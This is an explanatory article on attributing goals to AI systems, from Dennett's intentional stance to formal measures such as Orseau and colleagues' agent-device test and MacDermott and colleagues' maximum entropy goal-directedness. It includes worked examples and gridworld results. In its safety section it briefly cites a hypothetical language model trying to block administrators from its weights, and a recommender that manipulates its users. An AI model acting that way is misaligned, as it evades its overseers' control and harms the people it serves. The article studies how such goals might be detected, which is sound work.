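# Explaining AI systems by the optimal strategy for a goal: instrumentalist accounts of goal-directedness and their critics

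## Explaining a system by attributing a goal to it

Instrumentalism about goals is the view that we may say a system has a goal when saying so helps us explain and predict what it does. The system can be a person, an animal, a chess program or a language model. The view comes from the philosophy of mind, chiefly from Daniel Dennett. In the past decade, some AI researchers have built on it because they want a principled way to tell whether a trained system is pursuing a goal, and which one. To predict a system's behavior from its goal, one works out the best strategy for that goal and expects the system to follow it, or something close to it. Much of the dispute about these accounts concerns this step.

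### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers someone playing against a chess computer who wants to predict its next move. One way is to start from the exact state of the hardware and use physics to trace the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until the machine prints its reply. Dennett calls this the physical stance. It would work in principle, but it would take an absurd amount of labour.

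When we take the design stance, we ignore a system's physics and rely on what each part is for. We do this whenever we expect a struck match to light. In principle, anyone with a copy of a chess program can predict its move by following its instructions, if nothing in the machine breaks. For strong chess programs, this is also hopeless in practice. Dennett already thought in 1971 that the best of them were too complex for their own designers to predict this way.

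So the opponent instead asks what the computer's best move is. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. The opponent ascribes to the computer a goal (checkmate, with winning pieces and defence as lesser goals), some constraints (the rules and the position) and some information (where the pieces stand, and perhaps that its opponent is too fond of trading knights for bishops). The opponent then predicts that the computer will make the most rational move given all of these.

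Prediction from the intentional stance assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is optimal. Dennett acknowledged that it can fail in several ways. The predictor may not know which goals and information to ascribe, the goals and information may not single out one best move, or the predictor may be a weaker player than the machine and so unable to find the move it will make. Another standing objection is that no real system is fully rational. Even when the method works, it may only narrow the options. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, remarks that the intentional stance can usually rule out only ninety percent of the legal moves in chess, which would leave three in a position with thirty.

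Why bother with it, then? Because of the cost of the alternatives. *Real Patterns* has an extreme illustration, which uses John Conway's Game of Life: a grid of cells, each on or off, where one simple rule fixes the next state of every cell from its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The grid has no randomness and no hidden parts, so anyone who applies the rule predicts it perfectly. One can also, in principle, build a general-purpose computer out of patterns of cells on the grid, and that computer could play chess. It would be vast. Dennett cites an estimate of about ten trillion cells for a self-reproducing version. Predicting its next chess move with the rule means calculating trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand generations. Predicting it from the intentional stance means looking at the position and finding a good move for White. The chess player's guess may be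 wrong, since the program may play badly or stray debris on the grid may wreck the computer in mid-game, but the chess player can at least finish the calculation. (Finding the best move is itself a calculation, of course, and not always a cheap one.)

### Instrumentalism and realism

Dennett calls something an intentional system if we can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He thinks the worry about whether a chess computer *really* wants to win is misplaced, because we calculate its behaviour the same way whether we speak of its desires or its "goal-specifications". The choice of stance is practical. An opponent does well to take the intentional stance and a repairman the physical one, and the two stances do not contradict each other. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) applies this view to AI, arguing that we are justified in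 ascribing mental states such as goals to a system when doing so is useful for predicting its behaviour.

Realists about goals, by contrast, hold that a goal is a state inside the system that causes its behaviour. In *True Believers*, Dennett says that realists treat whether someone has a certain belief like whether someone has a virus, an internal matter of fact that observers can guess well or badly, while their opponents treat it more like whether someone has style. Jerry Fodor was a particularly firm realist. According to Dennett's (1988) review of his work, Fodor took beliefs and desires to be real states with definite content that help cause what people do. A realist of this kind would expect something in the chess computer's memory or circuits to *be* the goal of winning and to produce the moves, whereas an instrumentalist can leave open what is inside the computer.

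Instrumentalists can still hold that goals are real. In *Real Patterns* Dennett defends what he calls mild realism, the view that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a point-by-point list. Listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form stripes with few exceptions, "ten black, ten white, and so on, with these exceptions" is a much shorter description. On this view, a goal is real in the way the stripes are. "It is trying to win" compresses a long record of moves, and people who use the pattern to make predictions will do better than chance. Dennett declined to say whether this makes him an instrumentalist or a realist.

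Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, wants to keep the notion of an intentional system but rebuild it without the instrumentalism. *Mild realism, causation, and folk psychology* (1995) defends Dennett's side, arguing that we lack sufficient reason to hold that beliefs are internal states that cause actions, or to think that everyday talk about beliefs commits us to that view. Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski, in *Unreal Beliefs*, report that the dispute has revived in recent years.

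The word "instrumentalism" can cause confusion. In their critique *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) introduce instrumentalist accounts as holding that goals cause behaviour. For example, the mouse heads for the cheese because it has that goal, or because it is directed at it. By the definitions above, this view is realism. In their discussion section, they say that Dennett does not hold it. They attribute the causal link between inner state and action to belief-desire-intention frameworks, a family of theories in the philosophy of action, whereas on Dennett's account a reason is the best explanation that someone could give for an action.

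The discussion section describes Dennett's view correctly, though he does accept causal talk in a weak sense. In a note to *Real Patterns* he argues that whoever finds a predictive pattern of this sort has found a causal power. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window in New York and the same sign in Tokyo. What passers-by take the sign to mean predicts the size of the crowd far better than its colour or typeface does. This gives the pattern causal power without requiring the goal to be a separate item in anyone's head. From here on, "instrumentalism" means Dennett's view that attributing a goal commits us to a useful pattern in the behaviour, but to nothing in particular about the inner workings that produce it.

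Part of the confusion may come from the formal literature, which makes heavy use of causation. MacDermott and colleagues hold that pursuing a goal is about having a particular causal effect on the environment. The causal link they describe runs from the system's action to its outcome, and they include no link from an inner goal to the action.

### The basic terms, with a mouse

Besides the chess computer, Dennett gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another. Everyone knows which way it will go, and "it wants the cheese" is a good enough explanation. Comparing a goal with behaviour numerically requires more exact terms, which a simpler example from MacDermott and colleagues can introduce. A mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, and the cheese is at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and turns left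 or right once.

A *policy*, or *strategy*, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. This mouse faces two situations and has two actions, so two numbers specify its policy: the probability that it turns left when the cheese is on the left, and the probability that it turns left when the cheese is on the right.

A *utility function* makes a goal precise by assigning a number to each outcome. For the mouse's goal of getting the cheese, MacDermott and colleagues assign +1 if the mouse gets it and −1 if it does not. The *expected utility* of a policy is the average of these numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability under that policy. A mouse that gets the cheese with probability *p* has expected utility *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1), which is 2*p* − 1.

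| Policy | Chance of getting the cheese | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Turn towards the cheese every time | 1 | +1 |
| Turn towards it with probability 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always turn left | 0.5 | 0 |
| Turn away from it every time | 0 | −1 |

An *optimal strategy* is a policy with the highest expected utility for a given goal in a given environment. Here the only optimal strategy is to turn towards the cheese every time. If cheese lay at both ends of the corridor, every policy in the table would score +1, so all of them would be optimal.

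Most systems of interest act many times in a row, so a single turn shows only a little of their behaviour. Repeated action is usually modelled as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a utility for each state, which is added up over the steps. Suppose the corridor has five squares, and the mouse starts on the middle one and has two moves. A state is then the mouse's square together with the place of the cheese. The optimal policy is to step towards the cheese in every state, and a mouse that follows it always gets there. A coin-tossing mouse gets there one time in four, because both tosses have to fall the right way. How the mouse reached its square makes no difference to what happens next. If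 it did, say because a mouse that has walked further is more tired and more likely to stumble, the modeller would have to include tiredness in the state.

An instrumentalist can test whether to attribute a goal to a system by proposing a utility function, working out the optimal strategy for it, and comparing that strategy with what the system does. Suppose an observer watches the one-turn mouse for a hundred trials. If it turns towards the cheese every time, the hypothesis that it wants cheese predicts all hundred turns, whereas blind guessing would get about fifty right. If it turns towards the cheese only 53 times, the hypothesis does barely better than guessing. A mouse that always turns left is perfectly predictable, but the hypothesis that it wants the cheese doesn't help predict its turns, so predictability alone gives no reason to attribute this goal. If a mouse turns towards the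 cheese eighty times, the hypothesis is partly successful, and scoring it requires a formal measure.

### Watching the system and looking inside it

*Behavioural* accounts of goal-directedness, such as MacDermott and colleagues', are based only on what a system does. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, describes a more recent behavioural test, an evaluation protocol for AI systems called FIT-Eval. One of the protocol's dimensions is purpose, whether the system forms a stable goal and keeps it. Evaluators look at how well the goal survives ambiguity, whether the system resists attempts to redirect it, and whether its actions stay consistent over several turns. A system at level 1 can restate its goal but is unstable or easy to redirect, one at level 2 keeps its goal within a single context, and one at level 3 keeps it through distractions. The levels serve as thresholds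 for managing a system's risk. Level 0, which covers purely reactive behaviour, is labelled "no goal representation". This is an odd label for a behavioural test, because whether a system contains a representation depends on its internals.

Researchers who take a *mechanistic* approach look for the goal in the system's internal states, for instance by training a second model to recognise goal-directedness from the activity inside a neural network. MacDermott and colleagues grant that this could have advantages over their own approach. Someone who could work out the algorithm a network has learned might be able to tell which features of the world the system is directed at, and the answer might remain correct when circumstances change. In 2024 they judged that the tools for doing this were at a very early stage.

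Behavioural accounts correspond only loosely to instrumentalism, and mechanistic accounts only loosely to realism. Whether an account is behavioural or mechanistic depends on the evidence it uses, while instrumentalists and realists disagree about what attributing a goal means. A realist can therefore infer an inner goal from behaviour, as a doctor infers a virus from a cough. MacDermott and colleagues, who start from Dennett, hope to apply their measure to a network's hidden states as well as its behaviour.

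AI safety researchers care about goal attribution because many of the harms they fear would come from systems that pursue goals, including goals nobody specified. They want to detect such goals before the systems do damage. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a language model that tries to block administrators from accessing its weights, the numbers set during training.

Rajcic and Søgaard write that explaining behaviour by appeal to the optimal strategy is often "neither computationally possible nor meaningful". They call it impossible because in many cases nobody can calculate the optimal strategy. Their one reason for calling it meaningless is that any departure from the optimal strategy in parameter space can lie almost arbitrarily far from the target goal in conceptual space. Parameter space is the space of all settings of a model's adjustable numbers, in which two models are close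 if their numbers are close. Conceptual space orders goals by how similar people judge them to be. If Rajcic and Søgaard are right, a model whose numbers differ only slightly from those of a perfect cheese-seeker might be pursuing something that nobody would consider similar to cheese.

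## How formal measures turn a goal into a predicted strategy

A mouse that wants cheese might turn towards it only 80 times in 100. The optimal strategy assigns zero probability to a wrong turn, so if we predict from that strategy alone, a single wrong turn rules out the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese. A usable prediction also needs a model of how a system with that goal makes mistakes.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) built one such model in *Agents and Devices*, and MacDermott and colleagues built another in 2024. Both start from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a system's reward function (here called its utility function) from its behaviour. These methods usually assume that the system has a goal and try to identify it. Orseau and colleagues instead estimate the probability that a goal describes the system better than a mechanical rule does, and MacDermott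 and colleagues measure how strongly the system's behaviour reflects a given goal.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues treat "agent" and "device" as two ways of describing the same system. A device description gives a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an agent description gives the function the system optimises, from which the observer works out the outputs.

They take three examples from Dennett. For a falling stone, "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the parabolic path, while Newtonian physics predicts it directly, so the device description is better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, only takes in a board position and outputs a move. But its device description is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary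 numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is six words long. An agent description can therefore suit a system that does no planning when it moves.

Bayes' rule turns this preference into a number. Orseau and colleagues start from even odds. Let G be the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, gave to the moves the system made, and let D be the probability that the device descriptions gave to the same moves. Then

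P(agent | moves) = G / (G + D)

G is an average over the candidate goals, and D is an average over the candidate rules. With four equally weighted goals, a goal that fits perfectly contributes only a quarter of the probability it assigns to the behavior, so nobody can make G exceed D just by adding goals until one fits.

In the most general version, the device list contains every computable rule, and each rule's weight halves with every extra bit of its description. The problem is that a general programming language can express a planner, so any agent description can be rewritten as a device description by adding the planner's code. This reduces the weight by a fixed factor, which soon matters little as the record grows. Orseau and colleagues suggest weights that also count a rule's computing time. But time spent planning would then count against devices and not agents, so everything may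 start to look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalising the agents too, for example by counting the length of each goal's description twice. These problems don't arise in their experiments, which use short lists of goals and a simple class of devices.

### The likelihood of a run of moves

Scoring a goal first requires finding the best action in every state. In their gridworld, where the system moves one square at a time, Orseau and colleagues give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 everywhere else, and they discount delayed rewards. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. A move that reaches the goal is worth 1, the best move from one square further back is worth 0.9, the next 0.81, and so on. The best action in each square is the one with the highest value, though several may tie. Calculating these values for the whole grid is called solving the MDP.

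The next step is to allow for mistakes. The agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε, where ε is the error rate, and otherwise picks one of the other actions at random with equal probability. This is a slight variant of what reinforcement learning researchers call an ε-greedy policy.

Take a system that makes ten moves with four actions to choose from each time. For some goal there is exactly one best action at every move, and the system takes it nine times. If we knew ε, the likelihood of this run would be (1 − ε)⁹ × ε/3, since there are nine hits and one miss, and the miss could have been any of three actions. We don't know ε, so Orseau and colleagues treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally probable and average over them. The average has a closed form. For a run of T moves, of which H are best actions, in a world with A actions and mₖ best ones at move k,

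likelihood = (product of 1/mₖ over the hits) × (product of 1/(A − mₖ) over the misses) × 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, H)

where C(T, H) is the number of ways to choose which H of the T moves were the hits. The formula is easier to read from the right-hand end. All eleven possible numbers of hits, from none to ten, are equally probable beforehand, which gives 1/11. The single miss could have come at any of ten places, which gives 1/10, and it could have been any of three actions, which gives 1/3. The product is 1/330.

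Under random choice, every run of ten moves has probability 4⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. This run is therefore about 3,200 times as probable under the goal as under random choice. The same calculation for other numbers of hits gives the following results.

| Best actions taken, out of ten | Likelihood for the goal | Compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/11 | 95,000 times as probable |
| 9 | 1/330 | 3,200 times |
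| 8 | 1/4,455 | 235 times |
| 7 | 1/35,640 | 29 times |
| 5 | 1/673,596 | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 1/2,886,840 | 0.36 times |
| 0 | 1/649,539 | 1.6 times |

With one mistake, or even three, the goal still predicts the system's choices better than random choice does. At two or three hits, about what chance would produce, the goal predicts worse because its probability is spread over many levels of skill that did not occur. In the bottom row, a system that never takes the best action gets a ratio slightly above 1, because the range of error rates extends to 1 and an error rate near 1 describes avoidance rather well.

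The agent descriptions have to do better than the device descriptions, and random choice is only a baseline here. In the experiments, a device's move depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of four coloured balloons). That makes 24 contexts, and about 280 trillion ways of assigning one of four moves to each. Orseau and colleagues also let the devices make errors. In each context, they start by weighting all probability distributions over the four moves equally, then update on what the system does. If the system has made the same move all *n* times it has been in a context, the probability that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 4), which is a quarter at first, then two fifths, then a half.

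This calculation gives ten identical moves in one context a probability of 1/286. If each move is also the only best move towards one of four goals, the agent description gives them a probability of at least 1/4 × 1/11, or 1/44, which is at least 6.5 times as high. The advantage is modest, even though every move was optimal, because the rule "keep going straight" also predicts the moves well.

### Six trajectories

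In the experiments, a yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. Each candidate goal is to reach one of the balloons. Orseau and colleagues steered the triangle along trajectories they chose and scored each one. They report the negative natural logarithm of each likelihood, so a smaller number is better and a difference of 2.3 means the likelihoods differ by a factor of ten.

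| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then off to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
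| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The trip to the blue balloon takes almost twice as long as necessary, but the agent description is still nearly 100,000 times as probable as the device description. Orseau and colleagues attribute this to the balloon being hard to reach. Even a slow trip there, along a winding route through the walls, is hard to explain with a rule about the cell in front.

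The wall-follower is a less clear-cut case than the scores suggest. Orseau and colleagues consider the view that the system is trying to avoid walls, but reply that a simple reactive rule removes the appearance of agency. However, avoiding walls was not among the four goals. The scores show that the rule explains the behavior better than "it wants a balloon" does, but not how the rule would compare with a goal that fits the trajectory. (The published figures are slightly inconsistent, since the two likelihoods differ by 25 logarithmic units and the stated posterior implies a difference of 17, but either difference overwhelmingly favors the rule.)

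For the random moves, both descriptions score slightly worse than guessing each move with probability one in four, which would score 138.6. The 0.92 posterior for "device" therefore only compares two descriptions that both predict poorly, and a reader who saw only the posterior would not know this.

The measure has to be extended to handle goal switching. A system that heads for one balloon, then changes course and goes to another is badly suboptimal for both. With a single goal for the whole trajectory, the agent score is 92.14, much worse than the device's 64.49. Orseau and colleagues cite psychological work by Baker and colleagues, who found that people often switch goals on the way, and therefore average over sequences of goals. At step *t* the system keeps its current goal with probability t/(t + 1) and may switch with probability 1/(t + 1), so switches become less likely over time.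 This lowers the agent score to 30.30. If no switch occurs, allowing for switches adds at most ln(t + 1) to the agent score, which is under 5 after a hundred steps. For technical reasons, Orseau and colleagues also replace the smooth average over ε with fifty fixed values.

The switching model also gives each balloon a probability, which it updates as the triangle moves. In the middle of this trajectory, it can rule out one balloon but can't distinguish between the others, because the triangle is in a corridor that leads towards all the others. It settles on green only after the triangle has passed the entrance to the middle corridor. As in this case, the optimal strategy often fits several goals, and longer observation does not always show which one is being pursued.

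### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

An ε-greedy agent makes every mistake with equal probability, so it is as likely to walk off a cliff as to take a path one square longer than necessary. MacDermott and colleagues wanted a less arbitrary model of error and based one on the principle of maximum entropy.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. For a single choice it is the average of −ln(probability of the option chosen), so a fair coin has entropy 0.69, an 80:20 choice has 0.50 and a certainty has 0. Under the maximum entropy principle, we adopt the most unpredictable distribution that meets the requirements we have reason to impose, because anything more definite would add unsupported assumptions. Here the requirement is a level of expected utility. For each level that some policy can reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches exactly that level and is otherwise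 as random as possible. Together these policies describe a system with the given goal at every level of competence.

They define maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, by how well the best of these policies predicts the system. In symbols, for a system with policy π and a goal with utility function U,

MEG(π, U) = the maximum, over the maximum entropy policies for U, of the average of Σ [ln(probability of the action taken) − ln(1/number of actions)]

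The sum is over the system's decisions, and the average is over what the system itself does. The subtracted term is the score of blind guessing, so a system scores 0 if the goal doesn't help predict its behaviour. If a recording of the system's behaviour is available instead of its policy, the average is over the recording.

### Why the predicted policies are soft-optimal

For a single decision, a few lines of calculus give the form of the maximum entropy policy. We want probabilities p(a) for the actions that maximise −Σ p(a) ln p(a), subject to two constraints: they sum to 1, and the expected utility Σ p(a)u(a) has the required value. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint and sets the derivative to zero. This gives ln p(a) = βu(a) + constant, and therefore

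p(a) = exp(βu(a)) / Σ exp(βu(b)), with the sum over all actions b.

This is a *soft-optimal policy*, and the multiplier β is its *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the policy chooses uniformly at random. As β grows it concentrates on the best action, and in the limit it is optimal. Negative values describe a system that leans towards the worst action. The relative probability of two actions depends on the difference in their utilities, so mistakes that lose more utility are rarer. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9 and 0. With β = 1 the system takes the best action 73 percent of the time, the second-best 27 percent of the time, and the worst about once in 30,000 choices. An ε-greedy agent that chooses the best action equally often would choose the worst more than one time in eight.

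With many decisions in a row, the utility of an action has to include everything that follows from it. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the derivation, which goes back to Brian Ziebart's work. Computing the policy directly would mean enumerating exponentially many possible futures. One can instead work backwards from the last step, as in ordinary planning. The ordinary method, value iteration, gives each state the value of its best action. *Soft value iteration* replaces that maximum with a soft maximum:

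(1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × value of each action)

If one action is far better than the rest, the state's value is almost the same as that action's. If two actions are equally good, the state is worth ln 2/β more than either of them. Gleave and Toyer describe the resulting system as collecting reward plus a bonus for randomising, so it tends slightly towards states with several decent options.

They warn against maximising the entropy of whole trajectories, states included. In a world with chance in it, this would favour actions simply because their results are uncertain, and the model would predict reckless behaviour that the goal doesn't support. MacDermott and colleagues use Ziebart's *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the system's own choices, each given the information available at the time.

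The allowance for error matters as much for people as for mice. Gleave and Toyer point out that a recorded set of demonstrations may not be perfectly optimal for any interesting goal, but that a soft-optimal model still gives it a positive probability.

### Computing the score for a known goal

The algorithm for a known utility function adjusts a single number, β, starting from any value. At each step, it uses soft value iteration to find the soft-optimal policy for the current β and calculates that policy's average utility. It then raises β if the real system gets more utility than this policy and lowers β if it gets less, in proportion to the difference. When the two match, the algorithm calculates how well the policy predicts the system. The predictive score has a single peak as β varies, so the procedure can't get stuck at a lower peak.

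For example, the mouse that heads for the cheese with probability 0.8 earns 0.6 on average. At β = 0 the model chooses a direction at random and earns 0 on average. The difference is 0.6, so with a step size of 1, β rises to 0.6. The model now earns 0.54, so β rises by the difference of 0.06 to 0.66, then to 0.68, and converges to ln 2, about 0.69. At that value the model, like the mouse, heads for the cheese with probability 0.8.

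The model's average log probability for the mouse's turns is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a coin toss it is ln ½ = −0.69. The difference is 0.19, and this is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always heads for the cheese would push β up without limit. The algorithm never arrives, but its predictions approach certainty, with log probability 0, and the score approaches 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. (That β for the first mouse and the score of the second are both 0.69 is an accident of the numbers.)

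Per turn, 0.19 may look small. But MEG is an average log likelihood ratio, and it adds up over repeated observations. For mice whose behaviour over a hundred turns matches their average exactly:

| Chance of turning towards the cheese | Best-fitting β | MEG per turn | Goal compared with coin toss, over 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | 0.69 | 10³⁰ times as probable |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 230 million times |
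| 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | No difference |
| 0 | −∞ | 0.69 | 10³⁰ times |

The mouse that always turns left belongs in the fourth row, because no setting of β for the cheese-seeking goal helps to predict its behaviour. With two actions and one decision, the soft-optimal model is the same as an ε-greedy model with an error rate of 0.2. The two models differ only when there are more actions or more steps. MEG uses the best-fitting β, while Orseau and colleagues average over ε. Choosing the best value after seeing a short record makes the goal look more predictive than it is. For example, setting ε to 0.1 would have raised the likelihood of the ten-move run above from 1/330 to about 1/77.

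### What MacDermott and colleagues prove

Multiplying a utility function by a nonzero constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged. A measure of goal-directedness needs this property because nothing about the mouse settles whether the cheese is worth 1 or 2. A simpler measure that fixes β at 1 and puts the utility function straight into the soft-optimal formula lacks it. Under that measure, a mouse that always gets the cheese has an average log probability of −0.13 when the utilities are +1 and −1, but −0.018 when they are doubled, so it would look more goal-directed towards the doubled utility function. MEG avoids this by adjusting β, so doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the policy unchanged.

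The constant can also be negative, which explains the last row of the table. For the goal of getting the cheese, a mouse that always runs away from it scores as high as a mouse that always runs to it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by saying that they measure how unlikely the performance is to be an accident. They mention that one could add a minus sign to the scores of systems that do worse than chance.

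A second result shows that MEG lies between 0, the score of a system that acts purely at random, and the sum of ln(number of actions) over all the decisions. A system reaches the maximum if it follows the only optimal policy, or the only worst one. The maximum is 13.9 for ten moves with four actions each and 0.69 for the mouse's one turn, so raw scores from tasks of different sizes are not comparable. If several actions are tied for best, a soft-optimal policy divides its probability among them, so even a perfect system scores below the maximum.

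They also prove that a system has a MEG of 0 for any utility function it cannot affect. If the mouse's turn made no difference to whether it got the cheese, every policy would have the same expected utility. The most random of these policies is the coin toss, so the score would be 0 whatever the mouse did. Critics point to cases of this kind where the measure gives odd results.

### When the goal is unknown

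An analyst may suspect that a content recommender manipulates its users but not know what it is steering them towards. For such cases, MacDermott and colleagues define MEG for a class of utility functions as the highest score that any member achieves. The analyst still has to choose which variables the utility functions depend on. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the invariance result means there are only three functions to try: one that favours getting it, one that favours missing it, and one that is indifferent.

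For larger classes of utility functions, a neural network represents the utility function, and the search adjusts the network's parameters together with β. The search can miss the best utility function, so its result is a lower bound on the measure's true value.

They also prove, for this version, that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the best-fitting goal about the intermediate outcome as for the best-fitting goal about the distant one. A system with a goal about next week must therefore already look goal-directed about tomorrow, so an observer need not wait a week for evidence. But the observer may be unable to tell the two goals apart in the meantime.

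### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions on CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The system starts in the top left corner, the goal square is in the top right, and a cliff runs along the top row between them. The reward is −10 for a cliff square, 10 for the goal square, and −1 for every other square. With probability 0.3, the wind blows the system one square further up than its chosen move would take it, so the direct route along the edge is risky. The unknown goal could be any utility function over squares that a small neural network can express.

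The first experiment measured how the score falls as a policy gets worse, using ε-greedy policies, which act at random more often as ε increases.

| ε | MEG, known goal | MEG, unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

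Both columns fall towards zero, as they should, because a policy close to pure chance doesn't look directed at anything. MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss the size of the numbers in the first row. In their other experiment, an optimal policy for a single goal square scores 37.8. A policy that errs only occasionally scores 2.4, so a small amount of randomness removes more than nine tenths of the score. The likely reason is a mismatch between the two models of error. When an ε-greedy policy errs, it is as likely to step towards the cliff as to make a harmless detour, whereas a soft-optimal policy almost never steps towards the cliff unless β is low. Fitting those few disastrous moves requires lowering β everywhere, which worsens the predictions of the good moves too. When the goal is unknown, the network can learn a utility function under which the slips lose little utility, and the score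 stays at 26.1.

The second experiment kept the policies optimal and made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three and four squares along the top row and the last column.

| Length of goal | MEG, known goal | MEG, unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

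MacDermott and colleagues report that the score for the known goal decreased as the task became easier. Their explanation is that more policies do well on an easier task, so doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. In the table, however, the score falls only up to three squares, then rises from 16.8 to 18.9 at four. This rise cannot be noise, because the calculation for a known goal involves no randomness. They do not explain it.

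The score for the unknown goal stays high throughout because the optimal policy always goes to the nearest goal squares. It therefore does just as well on a narrower goal that rewards only those squares, and fewer policies do well on that goal. An observer who trusted the higher score would conclude that the system's goal was to reach the near squares in particular, although the experimenters had built it to pursue all four. The first row also shows that the search gives only a lower bound. The network should be able to represent the true goal, at least approximately, so the best unknown goal should score at least 37.8, but the search averaged 34.3 over several runs.

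### What the measures need from the optimal strategy

The measures from Orseau and colleagues and from MacDermott and colleagues do not assume optimal behaviour. In Orseau and colleagues' work, the agent description scored clearly better for a system that took 66 steps to make a 36-step journey, and MacDermott and colleagues built their set of predicted policies to cover every level of competence. Rajcic and Søgaard describe behavioural definitions as relative to "a goal-optimal model configuration", and their complaint about the optimal strategy could mean that they think these accounts assume optimal behaviour.

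Both measures depend on the optimal strategy. Counting a move as a hit or a miss requires knowing which moves are best, so Orseau and colleagues solved the MDP for each of their four goals. MEG compares the system with soft-optimal policies, which are no easier to find. Soft value iteration goes through the same states and actions as the ordinary kind, and Gleave and Toyer remark that this part of the calculation "reduces to solving a planning problem". The algorithm solves the problem again each time it changes β and, if the goal is unknown, each time it changes the utility function. The algorithm must also be able to try out policies in the environment, so a recording of the system's behaviour is not enough.

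The calculation takes very little computing power for four balloons or forty squares, and MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop. They concede that it may well be intractable in large problems, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference sends them to different parts of the environment.

Later researchers have mostly built on these two measures or disputed them. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) note that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds, and study the same question in more complex environments. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some combination of goal and environment, which makes it harder to say what describing a system as an agent rules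 out. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether observers can in principle distinguish agents from non-agents in the way *Agents and Devices* requires.

Researchers still compare behaviour with an optimal policy when they study language models. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model move through grids of up to fifteen squares a side and checked each step against the best route, which they found with a standard search algorithm. The share of optimal steps fell as the grids grew larger and more cluttered with walls, so the model's error rate, in the terms of this section, went up. The error rate would rise if the model were less set on the goal, but also if it were just as set on it and worse at mazes, and neither ε nor β separates the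 two. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore replaces the optimal strategy with a more modest standard, the performance the system could have achieved by making full use of its abilities.

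## Allowing for mistakes and limited ability

The error rate ε and the rationality parameter β let us attribute a goal to a system that makes mistakes, but they do not explain why it makes them. Philosophers were debating this problem long before anyone fitted either parameter. In 1981, Stich objected that Dennett's assumption of rationality rules out everyday explanations of error. Others have proposed repairs that differ in how much of the optimal strategy they keep.

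### Stich's objection

The argument has four premises.

1. To predict a system from the intentional stance, we assume that it is ideally rational. It believes what it ought to believe, wants what it ought to want, and acts rationally on both.
2. People are not ideally rational.
3. We still explain their mistakes by what they believe and want.
4. It makes no sense to attribute a mistake in reasoning to an ideally rational system.

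If all this is right, the beliefs and desires in Dennett's theory are not the ones we ascribe to each other. Anyone who replaced our everyday notions with his would lose explanations we need.

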